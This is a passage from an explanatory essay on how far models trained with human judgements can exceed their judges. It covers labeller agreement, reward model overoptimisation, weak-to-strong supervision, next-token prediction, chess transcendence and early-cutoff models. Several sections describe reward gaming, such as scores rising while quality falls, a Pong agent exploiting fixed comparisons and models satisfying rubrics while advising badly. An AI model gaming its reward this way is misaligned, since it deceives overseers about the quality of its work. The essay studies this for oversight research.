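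Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers. When answers should have used only information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT's training added very little human data to the text that GPT-3 had learned from, so it probably brought out abilities that GPT-3 already had.

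### How often labellers agree

InstructGPT's training labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group, who had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. Choosing at random between two options would give 50% agreement.

The 72.6% is how often two judges agree, whereas the 73% from the Bradley–Terry formula is the probability that one judge picks the better answer. If each of two judges independently picks the better answer with probability *p*, they agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². If all pairs were equally hard, 72.6% agreement would therefore mean that each judge picks the better answer about 84% of the time. At a reward difference of 1, two judges would agree on only 61% of pairs.

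The reward models predicted the choices of the labellers they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other labellers with 69.6%. They predicted a labeller's choices about as well as another labeller would have, and no reward model can match every labeller when labellers disagree.

An earlier OpenAI paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), reports that its authors agreed with hired labellers on 38% of choices about sentiment and 46% about summaries, when guessing would have given 25%. The paper says that such questions have no unambiguous ground truth, especially when the answers are similar. It also warns that if the same group trains and evaluates a model, high ratings show only that the model fits that group. Ouyang and colleagues addressed this by having the second group of labellers evaluate InstructGPT, and they preferred it at about the same rate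 as the first group. But both groups came from the same vendors, and neither had written the customers' prompts, so they had to guess what the customers wanted.

### Why quality falls while the score rises

A reward model only approximates the judges. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) worked out how this happens as training optimizes more strongly against a reward model.

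Measuring the effect with people would have required an enormous number of comparisons, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and called its score the gold reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and tracked the gold reward of its answers.

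They optimised in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the model writes *n* answers and the computer keeps the one with the highest learned score. The other way was reinforcement learning. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold reward followed

*R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *βd*) for best-of-*n*

*R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *β* ln *d*) for reinforcement learning

Here *α* and *β* are constants that depend on the reward model (this *β* is not the penalty from the previous formula). The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β* and is back at zero at *d* = *α*/*β*. To see its shape, take invented values of 1 for *α* and 0.25 for *β*, and suppose that the learned score rises in proportion to *d*:

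| Answers sampled (*n*) | *d* | Learned score | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 150 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Somebody watching only the learned score would see steady progress throughout the decline. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula from data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000.

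Random noise in the reward model explains part of this. Suppose the learned score is the true quality plus independent noise, with equal variance. An answer with a very high score is probably both good and lucky, so only half of its advantage is real. True quality then rises more slowly than the score, but it never falls if the noise is normally distributed. As Gao and colleagues point out, the fall must have another cause, or the noise must have a different distribution.

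The most likely additional cause is that optimisation produces answers unlike any the judges compared. Suppose judges saw answers with zero to five examples and usually preferred those with more. The reward model may learn to add a point per example, which is accurate over that range. An answer with thirty examples then gets a very high score, although any judge would find it unreadable. No judge saw such an answer, so nothing in the training data corrects the mistake.

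Something similar happened when Christiano and colleagues used comparisons only from the start of training. In the game Pong, one program learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. When the researchers kept collecting comparisons during training, judges could see this behaviour and mark it down. Judgements collected during training are therefore more useful than the same number collected in advance.

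Larger reward models and more comparisons also delayed the fall. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. In Gao's experiments, the KL penalty had only the same effect as stopping the training early, though the researchers caution that this could depend on their settings.

Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem either. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), developers rearrange the formula for the best model to express the reward as *β* ln(*π*/*π*<sub>0</sub>), substitute that into the Bradley–Terry formula, and train the chatbot directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods of this kind, with GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of quality.

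### How much more comparisons help

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) study how the achievable improvement depends on the number of comparisons, a relationship that Gao and colleagues could not describe cleanly. They model the quality of each possible answer as a random draw from a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*. The best of *n* draws is typically about *σ*√(2 ln *n*) above average.

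There are two limits on how many draws a model can choose from. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different answers, and only a share *p* of these are relevant to a given prompt. Choosing the best of *n* answers also moves the model about ln *n* nats away from its starting point, so a limit of *K* nats on the divergence restricts the choice to about *e*<sup>*K*</sup> answers. Together these give

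improvement ≤ *σ* √( 2 × min{ *K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*) } )

If every compared answer is relevant and *K* is large, 1,000 comparisons allow an improvement of up to 3.9 standard deviations, and a million allow up to 5.4. A thousand times as much labour raises the limit by 38%. The formula also implies that developers should let a model drift roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

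The derivation assumes that comparing answers gives no information about other answers, whereas a real reward model generalises from one answer to another. The experiment is therefore better evidence. It used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people to make up to 300,000 comparisons. The square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. If this relationship also holds for human judges, developers will soon gain little by hiring more people to compare answers from the same starting model. This limit would not apply to comparing answers from an improved model, because those answers are new.

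### Agreement, confidence and length

So far, the judge has always been right about which answer is better. Suppose instead that a judge compares a correct but cautious answer with a wrong but confident one. The judge spots the error with probability *c* and then picks the correct answer. Otherwise, the judge relies on tone and picks the confident answer 70% of the time.

If judges spot 40% of errors (*c* = 40%), the correct answer wins 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 58% of comparisons, and the reward model learns to score it 0.32 higher than the wrong one. If they spot only 20%, the correct answer wins 44%, and the reward model learns to score it 0.24 lower. Reinforcement learning then makes confident errors more common. In this example, the reward model scores the wrong answer higher when judges spot fewer than about 29% of errors. Averaging over more judges doesn't help, because they share the same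 taste.

Reward models also learn to favour answers that judges agree with. If 60% of judges believe a popular myth and prefer answers that confirm it, the reward model will score the myth about 0.4 higher than the truth. Yang's slides list this kind of failure as a limitation of RLHF, because training rewards chatbots for answers that seem authoritative and helpful, whether or not they are true. The slides give no measurements.

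*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that models with less capacity, or less freedom to move away from the starting model, rely more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length during training changed how much quality the model gained for a given distance from the starting model, but it did not stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse. This would be expected if length is only one of many features that go along with quality in ordinary answers.

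### When judges make mistakes

Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, tested what happens to training when both the example answers and the comparisons are unreliable. They needed tasks with known answers, so they used school mathematics, database queries and the safe following of instructions. In place of unreliable humans, they used a small language model to write the example answers and a second version of it to make the comparisons. They trained a larger model on both.

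After training on the faulty examples, the larger model did better than the small one that had written them, but much worse than it did after training on correct examples. DPO on the unreliable comparisons then added little or nothing and sometimes made the model worse. When the researchers replaced the unreliable judge with one that always picked the better answer, DPO improved the model.

Ye and colleagues attribute the failure to the penalty on the model for drifting from its starting point. When the penalty was weak, the model over-optimised and learned the judge's mistakes. A strong penalty kept it too close to its starting point to unlearn the errors it had copied from the examples.

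Their alternative, iterative label refinement, uses the same comparisons to correct the examples:

1. Split the examples into two halves and train one model on each half.
2. Have each model write new answers for the half it hasn't seen, where it cannot simply repeat mistakes it has memorised.
3. Ask the judge to compare each new answer with the existing one, and replace the existing one if it loses. At most 15% of the examples change per round.
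4. Train a fresh model on the corrected examples, and repeat.

This method beat DPO in all four combinations of task and model size. The comparisons were necessary, because performance fell when the researchers replaced examples without using the judge.

Ye and colleagues argue that the examples will improve as long as the judge is right more than half the time, but the judge also has to be right more often than the existing answers are. In 100 pairs of an existing and a new answer, where only one of each pair is correct, a judge who is right 60% of the time picks 60 correct answers. If 50 of the existing answers were correct, the examples improve, but if 70 were, they get worse. Being right more than half the time is enough only if the new answers are at least as good as the existing ones.

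The researchers repeated the test with workers under time pressure, who had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 answers and up to a minute for each comparison. One worker, asked to explain random forests, a machine-learning method, described a forest missing from maps. Another worker later chose the model's correct explanation. Refinement again did better than DPO, which levelled off. However, the results most resembled the simulations with bad examples and good comparisons, so the workers could apparently still judge well in a hurry. The study is weaker evidence of how people judge answers they can't understand. It also covers only DPO, and Ye and colleagues leave open whether RLHF with a separate reward model would fail in the same way.

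### Critiques and rubrics

Another response is assisted judging, in which a model writes a critique of the answer and a person checks the critique. Instead of deciding whether a 400-line program is correct, the person might check whether line 212 fails when the list is empty, which takes much less time. People do miss mistakes that a critique could point out. Ye and colleagues cite 2024 work by McAleese and others that found flaws in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless". In the AI-assisted review of FrontierMath, models similarly flagged errors for people to check.

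A critique can be wrong too, and a judge who couldn't assess the answer may not be able to assess a persuasive objection to it. Critiques help most when the fault is hard to find but easy to confirm. They don't help if the model writing the critique overlooks the same faults as the model that wrote the answer.

Developers also hire judges who know the subject. *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, a February 2026 CNN report by Gold, describes the work of Alice Chiao, a doctor who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford. She is one of tens of thousands of experts who work with Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI developers. Chiao asks a model questions from her own practice, worded as a patient or a doctor might ask them, and looks for answers that are misleading, alarmist or unsafe. The experts grade answers with a rubric, a list of criteria they draw up after consulting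 others in their field. The model is then trained to earn good grades.

A rubric for a question about a child with a fever might give five points for asking the child's age, five for saying that a newborn with a fever needs a doctor at once, and two for plain language. An answer that meets the first and last criteria gets 7 points out of 12. Unlike a comparison, the grade shows what was missing, and ten yes-or-no criteria can provide up to ten bits of information. A rubric also makes graders less likely to reward a confident tone, since tone earns no points unless it is on the list. But a model trained to score well on the rubric can still learn to mention everything on the list while giving bad advice about something the experts forgot.

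Rubrics also require experts to agree on what is good. Mercor hired writers from the *Harvard Lampoon*, a humour magazine, to make a model funnier. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, told Gold that people disagree about what is funny, and that the company would need experts who know how humour varies from place to place. More expertise doesn't remove such disagreement, because there may be no single correct grade.

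### Faults that models missed without feedback

Chatbot users also judge the answers they get, usually without being asked, when they write replies such as "No, I said Tuesday". Earlier research had found this feedback too noisy to be very useful. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, September 2026) argued that the feedback was useful and that the models evaluating the results had failed to detect its benefit.

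The researchers took answers by OpenAI's o3 to 500 difficult questions, mostly about code and mathematics, and had Gemini 3 Flash write four faulty versions of each, 2,000 in total. Each version had a different kind of fault: cause and effect swapped, a crucial detail left out, a name or number replaced, or a logical condition reversed. Gemini also wrote a short, casual complaint about each fault, as a user might. Two models then tried to improve every faulty answer, once with the complaint and once without it. The researchers did the same with 1,000 real complaints from recorded conversations, after filtering out those that expressed only a personal preference, such as wanting a recipe to be vegan.

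A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether each revision had fixed the fault. In a separate test, it picked the revision it rated better, without being shown the complaint. The last column below covers only cases where the revision with feedback fixed the fault and the other did not, so there was a right choice.

| Faults | Revising model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge chose the fixed answer |
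|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% of 205 |
| Planted | Qwen3-8B | 49.2% | 80.8% | 80.8% of 574 |
| Real | Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34% of 215 |
| Real | Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 54% of 274 |

(For Qwen3-8B on planted faults, the paper's text gives 42.7% and 77.9% instead.)

Even vague complaints helped. In a smaller test, Qwen3-8B fixed 65.9% of planted faults when told the problem but not the solution, and 59.5% when told only that the answer was wrong.

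The judge did worst on faults that a model of similar ability could not fix alone. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's revisions, it chose the fixed answer 87.7% of the time for faults it could fix unaided and 72.2% for faults it needed feedback to fix. Revisions made without feedback changed the style more, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues think the judge was rewarding those changes. A developer who relied on such a judge would conclude that using feedback from users makes a model worse.

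The paper's title overstates the result, however. When the fault was the only difference between an answer and the original, the judge chose the original about 98% of the time. The 205 faults that Gemini 3 Flash fixed only with feedback were about a tenth of the total, so the judge must have been able to recognise most of them in a direct comparison, though it missed them when they were mixed with other changes.

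The results for real complaints are also much less certain. People checked a sample of the judge's decisions about whether a fault was fixed. Their agreement with the judge was 0.81 for planted faults but only 0.24 for real ones, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues speculate that user feedback contains information that models could not get by training on their own outputs. That may be true of feedback from real users, who know which day they meant or whether the code ran. In the larger experiment, however, a model generated the complaints. It could point out each fault because it had introduced the fault itself, and the revising model benefited as it might have from a person's complaint. The feedback was valuable because its source had information that the revising model had missed, and that source did not have to be human.

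## Whether a model can surpass the people it learned from

The second premise of the argument for a human limit is that a model trained on what people supply cannot become better than they are. Suppose ten people take a quiz with 100 questions. The average score is 60 and the best is 80, but on 97 of the questions at least one of the ten gives the right answer. A model trained on their answer sheets would do better than the average person if it scored 70, and better than all ten if it scored 85. It could score as high as 97 using only answers that at least one of them had written down.

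### Predicting text can be harder than writing it

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that the difficulty of predicting a text is not capped by the intelligence of the person who wrote it. One of his examples is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the two primes. To add a line, a writer can pick 89 and 97 and multiply them to get 8,633. A model that has seen only 8,633 has to factorise it to predict the 89. With primes hundreds of digits long, the writer's multiplication takes a computer a fraction of a second, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to reverse it. (Yudkowsky doesn't expect language models to manage this either.)

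Predicting more ordinary text can also be harder than writing it. To write the results section of a scientific paper, researchers run an experiment and record what happened, while a model has to predict the results from the description of the method. People may also spend hours on a paragraph, whereas a model has a fixed number of calculation steps for each token. And predicting which mistakes a particular writer is likely to make can take more understanding than making them.

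Yudkowsky also cites Ilya Sutskever's idea that learning to predict text means learning to predict the processes that produced it. Once the product is known, the second prime on each line adds nothing to the entropy floor, so a model that cannot factorise can still reduce its loss by learning how.

Commenters on Yudkowsky's post objected to one of its stronger claims, that the training task is harder than being a human. They pointed out that this compares a task with a level of ability. People also face tasks that nobody does perfectly, such as predicting what they are about to see, so by the same standard the tasks people face are also harder than being a human. The lowest possible loss also doesn't show how close a model of limited size will get to it. Other commenters replied that the argument needs only the weaker claim that a model at human level can still lower its loss by becoming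 more capable.

The weaker claim is correct, and it disproves the idea that next-word prediction stops rewarding improvement once a model reaches the human level. But it does not establish how capable a model will become. In Bachmann and Nagarajan's path puzzle, a model could have lowered its loss by learning to plan, but training failed to teach it to do so.

A model may also have an ability that its output doesn't show. If a careless blogger would probably write that 8,633 is 87 × 99, a model that can both factor the number correctly and predict the blogger's mistakes will continue the blog with the wrong factors. Yudkowsky compares such a model to an actress who plays an error-prone character but doesn't share the character's flaw. This is a fair reply to anyone who judges a model's ability by its imitations, but a user who wants the correct factors still needs a way to get the model to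 stop imitating the blogger.

In a 2023 interview, Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, whether next-word prediction could surpass human performance. Sutskever replied that one could ask a good enough model what a person with great insight, wisdom and capability would do. Such a person might not exist, but he thought the model could probably extrapolate from the people who do.

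The weakness of this reply is that the imaginary person has never written anything, so training has never corrected the model's predictions of what that person would write. It is easy to believe that a model could extrapolate to a mathematician who knows what existing mathematicians know and makes no careless mistakes, but much harder to believe that it could extrapolate to one whose ideas have never occurred to anybody, because the model would have to supply those ideas.

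### People and models at next-word prediction

*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) found that models predict web text better than people do. In the first experiment, 60 people guessed each next token in passages of web text, seeing the correct one after each guess. They were right on 29% of their 18,530 guesses. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same collection of text, and GPT-Neo-125M, which has about a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters, did better than every participant. Seven people made over 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and still scored between 26% and 32%.

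A person's first guess doesn't show how likely they think the other tokens are, and nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens. So in the second experiment, 54 people compared two tokens at a time. One was the token that came next in the text, and the other came from a small GPT-2 model. Participants rated how likely each was to be the real one, choosing from eleven options between 1% and 99%.

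Such comparisons are enough to recover a probability. If *r*(*x*, *y*) is how likely a person considers token *x* relative to the true token *y*, the person's probability for *y* is

*h*(*y*) = 1 / Σ<sub>x</sub> *r*(*x*, *y*)

If the true token is "mat", and a person considers "floor" and "sofa" each half as likely, the person's probability for "mat" is 1/(1 + ½ + ½), or 50%. Shlegeris and colleagues estimated the sum in the denominator from a sample of tokens that GPT-2 considered likely, and corrected for each token's chance of being sampled. They assumed that all participants assigned the same probabilities. By this measure, too, people did worse than small language models.

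The researchers acknowledge that the task was unnatural for people. Tokens can be fragments of words, and participants had not studied how GPT-2 divides text. When the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap shrank considerably, though they could not tell how much of the change came from removing fragments and how much from removing rare names. In the second experiment, some participants found the scoring hard to understand, and people who are bad at stating probabilities would score poorly even if they were good at predicting language. The participants also had hours of practice at most. Go programs are compared with professionals who have trained for years, but there are no professional next-token predictors. Shlegeris and colleagues think some people might beat small models with enough practice, but that even the best would very probably lose to much larger ones.

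Bachmann and Nagarajan raise a different objection, that models may win because they store more general knowledge than any person. This hardly counts against the second premise, because a model that has read more than anyone could in a lifetime has surpassed each of its sources in one respect, even if it reasons no better than they do.

However, the small models that beat people at prediction wrote much worse than people do. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a predictor has to consider every sensible continuation, while a writer needs only one. Much of the models' advantage may come from details that readers never notice, such as how often a certain kind of website puts a comma before "which". So a model can be better than people at predicting text without being better at anything the text is about.

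### How independent errors cancel

A group can be right much more often than its members. Suppose 101 people label a photograph as either a husky or a wolf. If each of them is right 60% of the time, independently of the others, the probability that the majority is right is

Σ<sub>k=51</sub><sup>101</sup> C(101, *k*) × 0.6<sup>*k*</sup> × 0.4<sup>101−*k*</sup> ≈ 98%

where C(101, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people out of 101. With three labellers it would be 65%, and with eleven, 75%.

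The majority's advantage depends on labellers making their errors independently. If a tenth of the photographs show a wolf beside a sledge and every labeller calls it a husky, the majority's accuracy is 88%. With ten thousand labellers it would approach 90% but never exceed it. Even when errors are independent, adding labellers lowers the majority's accuracy if each is right only 40% of the time. A majority of 101 such labellers is right about 2% of the time.

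When there are more than two possible answers, a model can learn the right one even if most labels are wrong, as long as the right answer is more common than any other. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) tested how far this holds for neural networks in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*. For each correctly labelled handwritten digit from MNIST, they added 100 randomly labelled ones. If the random labels are spread evenly over the ten digits, the correct digit gets 11 out of every 101 labels and each wrong digit gets 10. The network still reached more than 90% accuracy on new digits.

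A network that predicted those proportions exactly would give the right digit a probability of only 10.9%. Its cross-entropy loss would be very high, but its top choice would always be correct. Rolnick and colleagues found similar robustness on photographs, and also when they made wrong labels more likely to come from easily confused categories. Training did require a larger dataset, because the network needed more correct labels as the number of wrong ones grew.

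### Chess models that outplay their training games

A language model normally picks its next token at random according to its probabilities, so it sometimes picks an unlikely one. Developers control how often this happens with a setting called the temperature, τ. The computer raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the model gives "mat" 50% and "floor" and "sofa" 25% each, a temperature of 1 leaves these figures unchanged, a temperature of 0.5 raises "mat" to 67%, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 99.8%.

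Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Transcendence* that a low temperature works as a majority vote among the people a model learned from. Suppose one chess player always finds the best move in openings but guesses among ten legal moves in endgames, and another does the reverse. If openings and endgames are equally common, each plays the best move 55% of the time. A model that learns from both gives the best move a probability of 55% in every position, because one player always chooses it and the other chooses it a tenth of the time. At a temperature of 1, the model therefore plays no better than they do. But each of the nine other moves has a probability of only 5%, so at a temperature close to zero the model plays the best move every time.

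Zhang and colleagues prove general versions of both results. If all the experts contribute equally to every kind of position, a perfect imitator at a temperature of 1 performs at the average of its experts, so it cannot beat the best of them. This is an exact version of the second premise. At a low temperature, a model can beat every expert it learned from if the experts are good at different things, or if it learned from a single expert who makes random mistakes.

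To test this, the researchers trained small models, with 50 million parameters each, to predict the written records of games from the website Lichess one character at a time. The models were not given the rules, a board or the players' ratings. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from those up to 1300, and a third from those up to 1500. Each then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

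At a temperature of 0.001, the 1000 and 1300 models reached ratings of about 1500. A player rated 500 points above an opponent is expected to score about 95% against them, so the 1000 model clearly outplayed everyone it had learned from. Most of the gain came from a small number of positions. In the 1000 model's games, the low temperature raised the estimated probability of winning by only about two percentage points per position on average, but by more than five in some. We would expect this pattern if weak players play sensibly most of the time but occasionally blunder, each in a different way.

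The 1500 model did not surpass the players in its training games. Zhang and colleagues think this is because those games lacked variety. In common positions, the stronger players' moves were more alike, so there was less disagreement for a vote to resolve. They write that a player rated 1000 may be a noisy version of one rated 1500, but that the same is not true of players rated 1500 and 2000. Their explanation is plausible, although they could measure variety only in positions that many games share, which excludes most middlegame positions. Another possible explanation is that a network of this size cannot play much better than 1500 without seeing a board, whatever games it learns from.

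Lower temperatures also improved several language models' answers to reading comprehension questions, so the effect is not confined to chess. But Zhang and colleagues say that lowering the temperature removes errors and is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not. Amateurs played all the training games, and the models would have lost badly to a good club player. By contrast, AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, became far stronger than any human player.

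### Supervising a model that already knows more

Majority votes don't help when the labeller keeps making the same mistakes. A model might still avoid those mistakes if it learned something better before it saw the labels.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this with a small model in the role of the human supervisor. They trained the small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then trained a much larger model on those imperfect labels. For comparison, they trained the larger model on correct labels too. Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

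PGR = (accuracy with weak labels − accuracy of the weak model) / (accuracy with correct labels − accuracy of the weak model)

If the small model is right 60% of the time, and the large one is right 75% of the time after learning from it and 90% after learning from correct labels, the PGR is 15/30, or 50%. A PGR of zero means the large model is exactly as accurate as its supervisor.

Suppose the small model sorts film reviews into favourable and unfavourable ones but often misses sarcasm. The large model has already learned from text what sarcasm is. The small model's labels mainly have to indicate that the task is to judge whether the reviewer liked the film, and the large model can then apply what it has learned. But if it trains on those labels for long enough, it may also learn to repeat the small model's mistake of labelling sarcastic reviews as favourable.

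Burns and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 on language tasks using labels from a model at the level of GPT-2. GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap between that weaker model and a GPT-4 trained on correct labels. When they added a term to the loss that rewarded confident predictions, even when those predictions contradicted the weaker model's labels, GPT-4 recovered nearly 80% of the gap.

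The method worked much worse for reward models, where the large model usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. This is a serious weakness, because judging answers is the task where developers would most want to use supervisors who know less than the model. A model can learn the fairly clear meaning of a sarcastic review from text alone, but a preference between two answers depends on what a particular group of judges cared about.

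Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) connect the results to the cancelling of errors. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, they found that the large model gains more when its knowledge complements its supervisor's. They also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, which would leave less to gain. The larger model that Ye and colleagues trained on faulty examples, described in the last section, also recovered only part of the gap.

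A person can therefore train a model to outperform them at a task if the model already has the ability. Burns and colleagues point out that in their experiments, this ability may have come from people. GPT-4's training text contained many examples of humans doing these tasks well, but there would be no such examples for a task that no human can do. They also warn that a future model might imitate human supervisors' errors more easily than a small model's, because it will have read so much human writing.

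### Discoveries that nobody has written down

A conclusion can follow from several documents together even if none of them states it. Some medical papers had reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, and others that people with Raynaud's syndrome, which restricts blood flow to the fingers, tend to have unusually viscous blood. In 1986, the information scientist Don Swanson became the first to connect the two, and he suggested fish oil as a treatment. A small trial later gave some support to the idea. A model that has read both groups of papers has the information it needs to make the same suggestion, though next-word prediction never rewarded it for doing so.

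It is hard to test whether a model can surpass the people it learned from, because training text from today's web probably covers any known discovery. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed training a model only on text from before 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Models with early cut-off years now exist. Talkie's training text ends in 1930, and *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists others, such as the Ranke-4B family, with cut-offs from 1913 to 1946.

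*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) reports what the model talkie could infer about things it had not read. The clearest success was in programming. The researchers showed talkie a few short programs in Python, a language that appeared in 1991, and asked it to write new ones, allowing 100 attempts per problem. One prompt included a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet. Talkie changed a plus to a minus to produce the function that decodes it.

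This is real generalisation, because the answer was not in the prompt or, presumably, in any book from before 1931. But these models gave no more impressive kind of answer. All their correct programs were either single lines, such as adding two numbers, or small changes to an example in the prompt. The models trained on old text improved slowly but steadily with size, but all of them did far worse than similar models trained on the web.

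Talkie mostly described the future as a continuation of the past. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, the model's answers treated a second world war as unlikely and described a 2026 with steamships, railways and penny novels. Levine and colleagues also measured the model's surprise at nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

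A rising curve of this kind may partly reflect how much of the model's training text covers each period, and it doesn't measure how well the model reasons about the future. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model of classical Chinese with a cut-off of 1840, tested on histories that narrate events year by year. Its surprise began to rise before 1840, because the court chronicles that dominate its later training text end in 1820. Surprise also rose for later years in other models of older text, even when their training text did not end in 1840.

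Later facts also get into the training text through misdated documents and modern introductions and footnotes. The 13-billion-parameter version of Talkie had learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, despite its makers' efforts to filter the text. If it had produced a theory from 1935, they would have had to rule out that the theory was in its training text. Training it to hold a conversation added another risk, because a present-day Claude model judged its answers. A judge trained on text about general relativity might reward a model for drifting towards that theory, even if nobody intended this.

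A failure by one of these models would mean little at present, because they are weak even at ordinary tasks. On ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice school science questions on which guessing gives about 25%, *A Language Model from 1913* reports these scores:

| Model | Training text | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | Up to 1900 | 3.29 billion | 36.7% |
| TypewriterLM | 1700–1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3% |
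| Talkie | Up to 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | Up to 2019 | 1.55 billion | 50.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | Up to 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% |

Some of the difference comes from questions that would make no sense to a reader in 1930. When Levine and colleagues removed such questions from their own tests, the gap between Talkie and an identical model trained on web text shrank by about half. Bad scans explain some of the rest. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on old books read by conventional scanning software learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on versions that people had typed out. Simple cleaning of the scanned text raised this to about 70%. They estimate that over a trillion tokens of old text exist, enough to train a model at the level of the original ChatGPT, which few people would expect to discover general relativity.

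*Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026) instead uses a modern model, which avoids the weakness of models trained on old text. The researchers train the model to forget a famous algorithm, then ask it to find the algorithm again with different amounts of help. But people have written a great deal that builds on any famous algorithm, so a model that can no longer recall the algorithm may still know much of what follows from it.

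*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests that if AI systems could rediscover old theories, or find the hidden laws of artificial worlds, but still made no comparable advance in real physics, the obstacle might be physics itself. The remaining theories might be too complicated, or impossible to test by experiment.

Even a model that produced general relativity in 1911 would probably have produced many wrong theories as well. The text of the time contained one good way to choose between them, since astronomers had already found that Mercury's orbit shifts by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts. But general relativity also predicts how far the Sun bends starlight, and astronomers had to photograph an eclipse in 1919 to check that.

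## Rewards that a program, a proof checker or an experiment can decide

Developers can train models using a program, a proof checker or a measurement to decide whether an answer is right. The photographs of the 1919 eclipse were a check of this kind, and they favoured Einstein's theory over Newton's regardless of what physicists would have preferred. The third premise of the argument for a human limit is that no other source of correction can replace people. The more these checks can replace human judges, the weaker that premise becomes.

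### Eight answers to one question

Suppose a model has to find the remainder on dividing 7<sup>100</sup> by 13, which is 9. It writes eight solutions, and they end in 9, 1, 9, 3, 7, 1, 12 and 3. A program gives a reward of 1 to the two that end in 9 and a reward of 0 to the others. Training then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

advantage of an answer = (its reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

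The average here is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct solution has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Training makes every token of a correct solution more likely and every token of a wrong one less likely, in proportion to these numbers. To keep the model from changing too fast, training caps how much one update can gain from changing a token's probability and adds a penalty, like the one in InstructGPT's training, for drifting from a reference model.

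Every token in a solution gets the same advantage. If a correct solution includes a wrong turn that the model later corrected, training reinforces the wrong turn too. This tends to even out over many groups, because wrong turns are more common in solutions that fail.

If all eight solutions are right, or all eight are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question. On a hard question where only one of the eight is right, that solution has an advantage of +2.65, so training reinforces rare successes most strongly.

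The developers needed only the question, the correct answer (9) and a program that can compare two numbers, so nobody had to write a solution for the model to imitate.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The Chinese developer DeepSeek used this method to see how far a model could get without human demonstrations of reasoning. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company started from a model trained on text and skipped the usual stage of imitating worked answers. The company hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning might restrict what the model tries.

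The questions came from mathematics, programming and logic. For mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a fixed format so that a program could compare it with the known answer. For programming, the computer ran the model's code on test cases. A second reward, with equal weight, went to answers that marked the reasoning and the final answer as separate parts. In each training step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, and training ran for 10,400 steps, for a total of about 5.3 million answers.

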